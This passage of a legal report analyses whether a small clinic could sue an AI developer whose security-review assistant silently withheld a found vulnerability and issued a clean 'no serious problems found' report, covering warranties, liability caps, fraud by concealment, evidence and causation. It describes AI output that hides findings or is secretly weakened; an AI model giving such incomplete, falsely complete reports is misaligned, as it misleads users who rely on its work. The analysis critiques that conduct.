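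The directive creates rights against a developer only once a country has put it into national law. The deadline is December 9, 2026, and many countries seemed likely to miss it. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress.

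Germany has since caught up. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed a new act on October 8 and published it on October 27, while Austria's bill had still not reached its parliament on December 4. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the German act as the first full revision of the country's product liability law since 1989. If a country misses the deadline, an injured patient there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the patient might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

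National laws will also differ a little. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information. Such an order could give a patient a readable account of when a filter removed findings. Finland's draft would let courts decide only how a defendant presents existing evidence. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have softened the requirement of "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier to rely on the presumptions, although the directive may not allow that change.

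The United Kingdom is outside the new regime. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the old European directive into UK law, still governs these claims in England. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, which leaves the status of cloud software doubtful. It also does not cover damage to business property.

A European clinic would therefore have to rely on contract or on national rules about fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it later withdrew it. The idea has returned to the European Parliament, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October. Brando Benifei, an Italian member who supports new legislation, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir,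 2026). Until legislators agree on new rules, the clinic's claim will depend largely on what the developer promised in its terms of service.

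## Contract terms, disclaimers and fraud by silence

The clinic accepted the developer's terms of service before it uploaded any code. A court would first work out what the developer promised in those terms and in its advertising, and then whether other clauses cancel those promises or limit what the clinic can recover. Such clauses usually protect a merely careless seller but often fail if the seller deceived its customer, so the clinic's contract case depends heavily on whether the assistant openly refused or reported "no serious problems found."

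### Advertising and express warranties

A warranty is a promise about the quality of what a seller supplies. For goods, the rules come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every American state except Louisiana has enacted. Under section 2-313, a seller makes an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them or describing them, if the statement becomes part of the "basis of the bargain." The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or mean to give one. Opinion and praise don't count, so a slogan like "smarter security for growing businesses" isn't a promise, but a claim that a product "checks every file for the ten most common security flaws" is.

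Real advertising for AI security reviews contains some of each. In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, its security-review agent, and reported that it had found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test projects. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement of Claude Code Security emphasised the product's function, which is to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review.

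A seller's description of its product may be more useful to the clinic in a lawsuit than OpenAI's figure. The figure describes a past test, and even a guaranteed 92% would allow the product to miss about one flaw in twelve, so a customer could not prove the guarantee false with one missed flaw. But if a seller describes a product as one that finds vulnerabilities and reports them, a product that finds one and deletes it does not match the description.

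The sentence "no serious problems found" fits section 2-313 poorly because it describes the clinic's booking system, not the assistant, and appears after the clinic has subscribed. The clinic would do better to use it as evidence that the developer did not deliver the review it had promised.

Sellers of conventional security software often promise more than AI developers do. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of CrowdStrike's annual report filed in March 2026, the company typically warrants that its cloud services will meet general industry standards and work materially as its help pages describe. Customers of one service, Falcon Complete, also get a limited warranty that covers certain costs if they suffer a breach, and CrowdStrike has bought insurance against those claims.

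OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 included a similar promise that its services would conform in all material respects to their documentation. Such a promise can help either the user or the developer, depending on the documentation. If the documentation promises users a notice whenever a safeguard blocks a request, a missing notice is a breach of contract, but if it discloses that the system withholds some security findings, withholding one is consistent with the contract.

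### Implied warranties and hosted software

Article 2 also adds promises that the seller never made. Under section 2-314, a merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes and acceptable to others in the trade. Security professionals would probably object to a scanner that hides what it finds. Under section 2-315, goods must suit the buyer's particular purpose if, at the time of contracting, the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. The buyer of a security scanner would easily meet that condition, but a clinic that subscribes to a general assistant online and asks for a security review three weeks later would struggle to do so.

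Both implied warranties apply only to goods, which Article 2 defines as movable things. Courts have long treated software on a disk as goods. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court compared a program to music, which becomes a good once it is recorded on a compact disc. A clinic that uses an assistant through a browser never receives a copy, so its subscription looks more like a service, but judges disagree about such cases. Amendments to the Code that many states have adopted since 2022 cover contracts that mix goods and services, but they don't turn hosted software into goods.

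If the subscription is a service, the clinic loses the implied warranties but can still rely on any express promises. Many states also require a business to perform a service with reasonable care. California law also implies in every contract a duty not to unfairly frustrate the other side's right to the benefits of the agreement, as Justice Corrigan (2024) described it in *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc*. A developer that accepted a request for a security review and secretly deleted the result would come close to breaching that duty.

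### "As is"

Sellers can disclaim most of these obligations. Under section 2-316, the words "as is" normally remove every implied warranty. Express warranties are harder to remove, because a court will ignore a disclaimer that it cannot reasonably reconcile with the promise. But many contracts contain a clause making the written document the whole agreement, and courts then often refuse to consider earlier advertising. That clause doesn't stop a customer from using the advertising to prove fraud, as the California Supreme Court held in *Riverisland v. Fresno-Madera* (2013).

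The terms a customer accepts depend on the plan. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including work done in Claude Code, so a small clinic with an individual subscription may have accepted terms written for consumers. Those terms require users to acknowledge that AI systems are "still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety." Business customers accept more under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which in January 2026 required them to acknowledge that factual statements in the output "may be false, incomplete, misleading" or out of date, and that nobody should rely on them without checking. In July 2026, the *Provision record* of ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, also listed an "as is" clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that disclaims any guarantee of quality, accuracy or reliability. OpenAI's 2023 business terms also offered everything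 "as is" except for the promise about documentation.

If the clinic sues for breach of contract, the developer will first rely on the clause in which the clinic accepted that reports might be "incomplete" and agreed to check them. But that clause, like a general warning that AI makes mistakes, does not disclose that a filter removes findings.

Anthropic's commercial terms also require business customers to pass the warning on to their own users. If a software company sold the clinic an assistant built on Claude and never told the clinic to check the output, the company would be breaking its contract with Anthropic. The clinic is not a party to that contract, but the software company would have trouble blaming Anthropic for a warning the company itself failed to pass on.

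### Clauses that limit damages

The clauses that matter most to the clinic are limitations of liability, which cap or exclude what one party can recover from the other. Such a clause often excludes consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from the failure, such as lost profits. It then caps any other damages, commonly at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used versions of this clause.

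The clinic's direct loss is the cost of getting the review it was promised, about $2,000 from a human reviewer. The $600,000 loss from the breach is probably consequential, so the exclusion would remove it before the cap applied. The cap would then reduce the $2,000 to the $240 the clinic paid for a year's subscription.

Section 2-719 allows both clauses in a sale of goods unless they are unconscionable, which roughly means so one-sided that a court won't enforce them. Limits on damages for a consumer's physical injury are presumed unconscionable, but limits on damages for commercial losses are not. A patient who never accepted the terms isn't bound by them.

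English judges have more freedom to reject a cap. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that relies on a cap in its own standard terms must usually show that the cap is reasonable. In *St Albans v. International Computers Ltd* (1996), faulty software overstated a district's population, which led the council to set its local tax too low and lose about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000, though the supplier had £50 million of insurance. The courts held that the cap was unreasonable. The clinic could point to the same imbalance if it sued under English law.

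### Caps and deliberate harm in California

Anthropic and OpenAI have generally chosen California law for their American contracts, so section 1668 of the state's Civil Code is important. Since 1872, that section has made contracts unenforceable if they exempt anyone from responsibility for their own "fraud, or willful injury to the person or property of another," or for a violation of law. Companies long argued that a cap on liability was different from an exemption because it left the injured party something to recover.

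In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025), Justice Liu rejected that argument for a unanimous California Supreme Court. New England Country Foods sold a barbecue sauce through the grocery chain Trader Joe's and paid VanLaw to make it. It alleged that VanLaw had secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it directly to Trader Joe's. Trader Joe's ended the relationship, and New England Country Foods sued VanLaw for $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages. A federal judge dismissed the case because the contract between the two companies excluded lost profits and capped other damages.

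The California court held that section 1668 forbids contracts from limiting damages for wilful injury, as well as from releasing a party from liability for it entirely. Liu wrote that the legislature did not mean to let parties negotiate "how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury." The rule applied even though both sides were businesses that had bargained over the clauses. The court added that section 1668 does not apply to a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one.

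That leaves the clinic with different answers for different claims:

| Claim | Would a cap or exclusion hold in California? |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract, even a deliberate one | Usually, unless the clause is unconscionable |
| Ordinary negligence | Usually, unless the service affects the public interest |
| Gross negligence | Probably not |
| Fraud, including concealment | No |
| Wilful injury to a person or property | No |

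Several older cases that Liu discusses resemble the clinic's. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a laboratory agreed to study a company's food-disinfecting equipment under a contract that excluded consequential damages. An appeals court enforced the exclusion against the company's contract and negligence claims. It accepted that the clause could not block a fraud claim, but found that the company had not shown any fraud separate from the breach of contract. A careless security review would probably lead to the same result.

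Defendants who knew more than they disclosed have fared worse in court. In *Klein v. Asgrow Seed Co.* (1966), a company sold tomato seed as an early-ripening variety although it knew that late-ripening plants were mixed in. The growers lost half a field, and the court refused to limit their damages to the price of the seed, as the company wanted. In *Epochal Enterprises v. LF Encinitas Properties* (2024), a tenant had waived any claim for lost profits in its lease, but an appeals court would not let the landlord use the waiver to avoid liability for failing to disclose asbestos. Both defendants knew about a particular problem and didn't disclose it, whereas nobody at the developer knew about the clinic's flaw.

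It is less clear whether a filter that withholds findings causes "wilful injury." The developer built the filter on purpose and could predict that some honest users would suffer breaches, but it wanted to stop attackers and gained nothing from the clinic's loss. The court in *New England Country Foods* assumed without deciding that the claims before it involved wilful injury, and Steptoe's *State Supreme Court year in review* notes that judges still have to decide whether every intentional tort qualifies. The clinic would be safer relying on fraud, which section 1668 names separately.

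Gross negligence means an extreme departure from ordinary care. A developer that measured its filter's mistakes and weighed the harm to honest users could show that it took some care, even if a jury thought it got the balance wrong. A developer that released a filter without checking how many reports of real flaws it deleted would be more likely to be found grossly negligent.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

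A Georgia case is now testing these limits on a much larger scale. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at over $500 million. Its complaint, filed that October, included claims for breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and product defect (Delta Air Lines, 2024).

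CrowdStrike pointed to its contract, which limited liability and excluded consequential damages. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on May 16, 2025 that the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass could proceed. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) quotes her reasoning, which cites Delta's claim that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains that the trespass claim survived because Delta alleged that it had opted out of automatic updates and CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

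Accounts conflict on whether Delta's fraud claim against CrowdStrike survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge dismissed it outright, while The Star reports that she let Delta pursue a narrower version about a promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door." The judge's wording fits The Star's account better, because she rejected claims about statements made before the June 2022 contract and described the fraud allegation as "more limited than the claim Delta has alleged."

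The ruling did not settle how much Delta can recover. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any award to "single-digit-millions." The judge was unsympathetic to Delta's arguments against the economic loss rule. According to Transportation Today, she reasoned that two sophisticated companies could have contracted out of the rule. The parties were still exchanging evidence in March 2026, according to CrowdStrike.

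The clinic's position is more sympathetic than Delta's because it is not a sophisticated company and could not have negotiated its contract terms. But the developer did not install anything that crashed the clinic's computers, so the clinic has no equivalent of Delta's trespass claim. It would need to show gross negligence or fraud.

### When silence is fraud

Ordinary silence is not fraud, because buyers and sellers don't normally have to tell each other everything they know. But under section 550 of the second Restatement of Torts, a party who intentionally keeps the other from learning an important fact is liable as if it had denied the fact. Section 551 also requires a party to disclose what it knows if its earlier statement would otherwise be a misleading half-truth.

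A clean report could fall under either section. "No serious problems found" informs the clinic about the search and its result but omits that the system deletes some findings. A filter that makes a shortened report look complete also keeps the user from discovering the deletion. A visible refusal avoids both problems because it makes no statement about the code and shows the user that something is missing.

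In *Rattagan*, the California Supreme Court considered whether a business can sue its contracting partner for this kind of fraud. Michael Rattagan, a lawyer in Buenos Aires, was the registered legal representative in Argentina of two Uber subsidiaries. He alleged that Uber hid from him its plan to launch its ride service there before completing the necessary registrations, although it knew the authorities would hold him responsible. Police raided his office three days after the launch, and prosecutors later charged him with aggravated tax evasion.

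The court held in August 2024 that such a claim can proceed alongside a contract if the plaintiff can prove the fraud without relying on duties that come only from the contract, and if the concealment exposed the plaintiff to a risk that the parties didn't reasonably contemplate when they signed. The economic loss rule does not bar fraud claims that meet both conditions, which removes one of the clinic's largest obstacles. Holland & Knight's *Commercial Parties, Transactional Lawyers and Litigators Beware* (2024) warned lawyers that the decision makes it easier for Californians to sue over fraud committed during a contract.

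Corrigan lists five elements of fraudulent concealment, and the clinic would have an uneven time with them:

| Element | The clinic's evidence if the assistant silently suppresses findings |
|---|---|
| The defendant concealed an important fact | Strong, if the fact is that the assistant withholds findings |
| It had a duty to disclose the fact | Fairly strong, because the clean report is a half-truth |
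| It intended to defraud the plaintiff | Disputed |
| The plaintiff didn't know, and would have acted differently | Depends on the clinic's own plans and records |
| The plaintiff suffered damage as a result | The breach, if an attacker used the withheld flaw |

Intent is the hardest element of fraud by silence to prove. The developer would say that it wanted to mislead thieves, not cheat a dentist. The clinic could answer that the developer can't tell thieves from dentists, so it built a system to mislead both. The clinic wouldn't have to show that the developer wanted it to suffer a breach, but it would have to show that the developer meant it to believe something false and act on it. A judge could find that a filter designed to leave no trace has no other purpose. The developer would have a better defense if it had left out the notice by mistake.

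The developer would also argue that the parties did contemplate the risk, because it warns in its terms that reports may be incomplete. The clinic's best reply is an earlier case that Corrigan reviews at length, *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004). A supplier changed how it ground a safety part for helicopters, so the part no longer met the approved specification, but it still sent a certificate of compliance with each delivery for fifteen months. The failure rate rose from 0.03% to 9.86%. The jury awarded the helicopter maker over $1.5 million to cover its costs and $6 million in punitive damages, which a plaintiff can't win for breach of contract alone.

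The buyer in *Robinson* knew that a supplier might deliver bad parts and had a contract that dealt with that risk, but it had not agreed to accept false certificates. According to Corrigan, the supplier could have "either provided truthful certificates or none at all." An AI developer has much the same choice between letting the system report what it found and having it decline to report. But the supplier knew its certificates were false, while a developer knows only that some of its system's clean reports will be false.

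*Rattagan* also suggests that a developer could protect itself by contract. A customer can generally waive the right to disclosure if the waiver is knowing and voluntary and the law allows it. A clause stating that the assistant may withhold security flaws without telling the user would protect the developer far better than a warning that answers may be incomplete. It would also discourage customers from buying security reviews, so a developer may not want to display it prominently.

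Concealment claims are also hard to bring in practice, because California requires plaintiffs to set them out in detail from the start, including what the defendant left out and when it should have spoken. A clinic that received a clean report cannot know these details unless a former employee, a researcher or the developer reveals them.

Under English law, silence alone is rarely deceit, but a half-truth can be. English law also doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud in obtaining that contract. German law forbids excluding liability for intentional harm in advance.

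### Deception under the FTC Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, does not have to prove intent under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 policy statement, the agency looks for a statement or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC has applied the Act to sales to small businesses as well as individuals.

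In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what the scanners could detect, and that one of them missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

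A security-review tool that finds a flaw and doesn't report it would be at least as misleading as Evolv's scanners, which allegedly failed to detect a knife, because a clinic deciding whether to hire a human tester would want to know that the tool withholds some findings. But only the FTC can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act, so the clinic would have to sue under a state consumer law. California's Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive practices and is available to businesses, but private plaintiffs can recover only money the defendant took from them, which here means the subscription fee. The clinic would recover much more on a fraud claim, if it could prove fraud.

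### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen is a well-known example of a company that used software to conceal its products' emissions. The software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road it reduced those controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. After American regulators exposed the scheme in September 2015, Volkswagen admitted installing the software in about 11 million cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The FTC sued it separately for advertising the cars as "clean diesel."

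A hidden filter works similarly. In both cases, engineers made the product behave differently from how it appeared to, and customers had no practical way to find out. Each sale or report then repeated the false impression.

An AI system that withholds vulnerabilities differs from Volkswagen's defeat devices in motive and legality. Volkswagen hid its software from regulators to sell cars that broke the law, and the Clean Air Act specifically bans defeat devices. No statute bans an AI system from withholding vulnerabilities, and the developer does it to prevent crimes, which a jury would find much easier to forgive. The two cases would be more alike if a developer tested its model without the filter, advertised the score and then sold the filtered version, because customers would be buying a product that performed worse than it did in the test.

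Apple's case is a closer match on motive. In 2017 it released an update that slowed iPhones with worn batteries to prevent unexpected shutdowns, and did not clearly tell owners. Some owners bought new phones when a new battery would have solved the problem. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2020 to settle with owners for up to $500 million and with a group of states for $113 million. The settlements show that hiding a restriction can be expensive even when its purpose is protective.

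In May 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Volkswagen liable for intentionally harming buyers in a way that offended good morals. The claimant had bought a used car from a dealer for €31,490 and recovered about €25,600, even though he had no contract with Volkswagen. This rule could help a European clinic because it covers purely financial harm, which German negligence law generally doesn't. But the clinic would need to persuade a court that hiding findings from honest users was immoral, not just unwise.

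### Disclosure in a system card

A developer might publish its policy in a document that few customers read. Anthropic did this when it mentioned its short-lived invisible limits on AI research in a long system card. Publication makes fraud harder to prove, because companies that want to deceive their customers do not usually disclose how they do it. It also lets the developer argue that the clinic could have discovered the truth.

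Cases about food and cosmetics labels suggest how far that argument would go. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), a snack's packaging showed fruits it didn't contain, though the ingredient list on the side was accurate. The Ninth Circuit held that reasonable shoppers don't have to check the small print to correct a misleading picture on the front. It qualified this in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), holding that the words "Nature Fusion" on a shampoo bottle were vague enough that a curious shopper should have read the back.

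A careful customer might look up what a vague phrase like "AI security review" covers, but has less reason to check a specific statement like "No serious problems found", which sounds final. The clinic was also less likely to read a system card than a shopper is to read the back of a bottle, since the card is a separate technical document that the clinic never had to open. A court would probably treat the disclosure as useful evidence of the developer's honesty but not as notice to the clinic.

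### The labs' own rules against hidden underperformance

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their models that oppose silent suppression. Since February 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* has included a default rule against misleading users and has treated deliberately withholding important information as "lying by omission." The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to shape Claude's character, is more specific. Claude may decline a task without giving reasons, but it should not hand over a weakened result while pretending otherwise, which Anthropic calls a form of dishonesty. Claude should also always tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

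The clinic could argue that these rules are promises, but it would probably fail. Both documents describe how a company wants its model to act, and neither company guarantees that training will succeed. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after the company's chief executive resigned over breaches of its ethics code. The Ninth Circuit held that the code was "inherently aspirational" and that publishing it was not a claim that everyone complied. A developer could also argue that its rules cover only the model's own conduct, and that a separate filter deleted the finding.

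That last point is technically correct but would sound bad in court. The rules are more useful to the clinic as evidence of what the developer knew. A company that has described secretly weakened answers as dishonest in its own rules can't easily claim that nobody there realized a hidden filter might mislead users. In negligence cases, many courts let juries consider a company's own policies as evidence of reasonable care, although breaking them doesn't prove negligence.

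The FTC may also give published rules more weight than the court gave Hewlett-Packard's code. For more than twenty years it has brought deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Those policies usually contained definite statements, such as a promise not to sell customers' data. "Claude will always tell you when it declines a request" would be that kind of statement if Anthropic used it in advertising.

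### The subscriber suits against Anthropic

The closest pending contract cases concern how much service Anthropic's subscribers received. In June 2026 Karl Kahn, a customer in Washington, D.C., filed a proposed class action in California over the Max plans, which cost $100 and $200 a month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*, Kahn alleges that the plans deliver far less than the "5x" and "20x" usage in their names. ChannelNews' *Anthropic Faces Class Action Over Claude Max Usage Limits* explains that the multiples apply to sessions that reset every five hours, and that separate weekly limits also apply. Anthropic declined to comment to The Next Web, and the allegations remain unproven.

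Kahn's case is about an express promise. The "20x" in the product's name is a number, so Anthropic can hardly dismiss it as sales talk, but it may be accurate for a session and misleading for a week. A judge who agreed with Kahn would accept that a literally true statement can mislead by leaving out a limit. The clinic makes the same argument about its clean report.

Isabelo Pascual's proposed class action, reported in August, is closer to silent suppression. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), Pascual claims that Anthropic kept charging subscribers full price for a worse service. He points to a change on March 26 that used up session limits faster at busy times, and to technical problems in March and April that weakened Claude Code's reasoning and made it lose context and repeat tasks. Anthropic acknowledged the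 technical problems, reset users' limits, and raised them on May 6.

Anthropic did not intend the fault that weakened the model's reasoning, whereas a hidden filter would reduce quality on purpose. If subscribers can recover money for an accidental decline that the company later admitted, a customer whose answers the developer secretly weakened would have a stronger claim to a refund. Neither case appears to have reached a ruling on the merits by early December 2026. Both suits centre on subscription fees, so a win for the subscribers might help the clinic recover its $240 but would not establish a right to the $600,000.

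## Proving that the silence caused the loss

To recover its $600,000 and not just its $240, the clinic would have to prove that withholding the finding caused the breach. Even then, the claim could fail because a criminal carried out the breach and the loss is purely financial.

### Evidence that the model found the flaw

When a system silently suppresses a finding, the clinic sees no sign of it, but the developer's computers may hold ample evidence. If a filter edits or replaces the main model's draft, the clinic could show a jury the original draft, which describes the flaw. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the flaw might appear there too. But written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer, and a developer could argue that a line like "this form might expose the database" was a guess the model later discarded.

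A classifier score is weaker evidence, because either a request for risky work or a risky answer can trigger the classifiers that Anthropic describes. If the request triggered one, the score shows only that the clinic's question looked like security work, possibly before the model had read any code. The clinic would need a log showing that the classifier blocked an answer and what that answer contained.

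Some suppression methods would leave no draft. Steering vectors, which Anthropic listed among its planned invisible limits on AI research, weaken an answer while the model is producing it. The developer's records might show that it had switched the intervention on, but not what the model would have written otherwise.

The developer's records may also be deleted before a breach happens. *Behold Mythos!* says that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. If the risk of a breach is 5% a year, the chance of one is about 0.4% within 30 days of the review and 23% within five years. Fewer than one in fifty of the breaches in those five years would therefore happen while the records still existed. Anthropic may keep some exchanges longer because it also looks for misuse after the event. American companies must preserve evidence once they reasonably expect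 a lawsuit, but routine deletion before anyone complains is normally lawful. A clinic that discovers a breach should therefore write to the developer at once and ask it to keep any records it still has.

If the logs are gone, the clinic could ask the court to order the developer to run the same version of the model on the same code with the filter switched off. Models give different answers on different runs, so one success would prove little. If the model found the flaw in 19 of 20 runs, a jury could reasonably conclude that it had also found the flaw during the original review. This test is possible only if the developer still has that version of the model and the clinic still has its code as it was on the day of the review.

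Neither method would help if the developer had removed the model's ability to find the flaw, because no draft would mention the flaw and a new run wouldn't find it. The clinic could test a version of the model from before the removal, but that would only show that the developer could have sold a better reviewer, not that it withheld anything.

A clinic that bought its assistant from a software company must also find out whose system lost the finding. Mukherjee and Chang propose mapping the people, companies and AI systems involved as a graph. Although it couldn't replace a missing log, the graph would organise the evidence, and a court could use it to divide fault among developers, companies that adapt or deploy a model, and users.

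### Whether the clinic would have repaired the flaw

The developer could next argue that the clinic would have done nothing even if it had known about the flaw. Many small businesses leave known flaws unrepaired for months. The clinic could reply that it would have made the repair because $4,000 was a low price, and support this with invoices for security problems it had fixed before.

The owner's testimony may not count for much. *The Role Of The Heeding Presumption In Failure To Warn Litigation*, from Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, reports that many states bar plaintiffs in product cases from testifying about what they would have done with a better warning, because courts consider such testimony self-serving and speculative. Some states make up for the missing evidence with a heeding presumption. Saitta (2009), in *Rivera v. Philip Morris, Inc*, explained that this allows a jury to presume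 the plaintiff would have followed an adequate warning, and leaves the manufacturer to prove otherwise. The law firm Winston & Strawn traces the idea to a comment in the second Restatement, which lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and follow it. The comment was meant to protect sellers, but some courts have used the same assumption to help people who received no warning.

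Whether the clinic can rely on this presumption depends on the state. The Nevada court in *Rivera* rejected it. According to a survey on JD Supra, Kansas recognises it and a federal court has applied it under Kentucky law. Bexis (2014), who blogs about drug and device litigation, lists Alabama among the states without it. A plaintiff there needs substantial evidence that an adequate warning would have prevented the accident. New York courts have disagreed about the presumption, and the state's highest court did not settle the question when it decided a major asbestos case in 2016.

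California courts have generally left the burden of proving causation on the plaintiff, but the plaintiff need not rely entirely on their own testimony. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a patient said the maker of an electroconvulsive therapy device had not adequately warned her doctor of its risks. The California Supreme Court held that she could prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. A clinic whose software supplier never received a proper notice from the developer could try the same argument, though the case was about prescription medical products.

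The presumption helps most when the missing warning would have given a specific instruction. If the notice would have said "Have a specialist review this code", the court can presume that the clinic would have hired one. If it would only have mentioned a restriction, the court would still have to guess how the clinic would have responded.

The clinic also has to prove that the attacker used this flaw and not, say, a stolen password. Suppose the evidence makes that 90% likely. If the assistant had reported the flaw, the clinic would have been 95% likely to repair it in time, so a report would have had about an 86% chance of preventing the breach (0.95 × 0.9). Now suppose the clinic complains only that it received no notice of the filter. It would have been 80% likely to hire a tester after such a notice, and the tester would have been 70% likely to find the flaw. The chance falls to about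 50% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9), which is barely enough to win. Jurors seldom multiply probabilities like this, but the developer's expert would probably show them the calculation.

This is awkward for the clinic because the missing notice is easier to criticise as careless, while the missing finding more clearly caused the loss.

English courts could reach a different figure. Under *Allied Maples v. Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a claimant must prove what it would have done itself, but can recover for a lost chance that depended on what somebody else would have done. If the clinic proved that it would have hired the tester, a court might apply this rule to the tester's 70% chance of success and award 70% of the loss.

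### The hacker's crime

A developer would point out that a criminal, not an AI system, broke into the clinic's records. Courts once held in most cases that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Under section 34 of the third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, a defendant is liable despite someone else's intervening act if the harm came from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Under section 19, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably gives another person the opportunity to do wrong.

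In the English case *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to lock it. A thief came in and stole her jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, even though a thief took the jewellery, because theft was exactly what locking the door was meant to prevent. A security review has much the same purpose as locking the door.

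Pennsylvania's highest court applied similar reasoning to hacking in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had stolen personal data about some 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital group and used it to file false tax returns. The court held that the crime did not excuse the employer, which had collected the data and allegedly stored it without adequate security. The case helps the clinic more on foreseeability than on duty, because UPMC stored the data itself, while the AI developer only looked at the clinic's code.

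In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the crime. A developer that restricts security findings would struggle to make that argument, because it built the filter to stop hackers from finding and using flaws. Even if it did not know who would attack the clinic, it knew that people attack software with flaws like this one.

The crime could still reduce the clinic's award. Suppose the clinic lost $600,000 and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the hacker, 20% to the clinic and 20% to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the clinic would receive $120,000 from the developer and probably nothing from the hacker. Under the third Restatement's volume on apportionment, a defendant who failed to guard against a particular crime would also pay the criminal's share, so the developer would owe $480,000, though states differ on this rule.

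### What would have happened without the assistant

How much the silence cost the clinic depends on the baseline, the situation with which a court compares what actually happened.

If the clinic relies on an undertaking, the baseline may be a world in which the developer never offered a review. The clinic must then show what it gave up because of the clean report:

| What the clinic would otherwise have used | Chance of finding the flaw | Yearly breach risk without the assistant | Yearly risk after the clean report | Share of breaches the clean report explains |
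|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| A basic scanner | 40% | 3% | 5% | 40% |
| A human tester | 70% | 1.5% | 5% | 70% |

American courts usually award full damages if the silence more likely than not caused the loss, and nothing otherwise. Only the clinic that cancelled the human tester meets that standard. The clinic that skipped the basic scanner also suffered a real loss, but it would probably receive nothing. Some states compensate patients when a doctor's carelessness reduces their chance of recovery, but they have mostly limited that rule to medical malpractice.

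If the system visibly refuses, even the clinic that had planned to hire a tester is no worse off, because it can still have the test done. If the clinic cancels the test anyway, the developer can fairly blame it for any resulting loss.

A contract claim uses a different baseline. If the developer promised to report the flaws its system found, the court compares the clinic's position with the one it would have been in had the developer kept that promise. Causation is easier to prove this way because the clinic doesn't have to show that it gave up another review, but the contract's exclusion of consequential damages would probably remove most of the award. In a fraud claim, the court would ask what the clinic would have done if it had known the truth, which makes the cancelled test relevant again.

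In the California Supreme Court case *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), a borrower also blamed his loss on silence. Kwang Sheen had two extra loans secured on his house and missed payments. He applied to change the loans' terms, and the bank never answered, though it sent letters that he took to mean nobody would foreclose. The bank sold one of the loans, and four years later the new owner foreclosed. Sheen alleged that the bank's failure to process his applications led him to give up other ways of saving the house. The court rejected his negligence claim because the bank had no duty to handle the applications carefully, so it did not have to decide whether he would have saved the house.

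But it left open two claims that Sheen had not brought against the bank: negligent misrepresentation, and promissory estoppel, which enforces a promise that someone reasonably relied on. The clinic has good reason to plead misrepresentation, since "no serious problems found" is a much clearer statement than anything in Sheen's letters.

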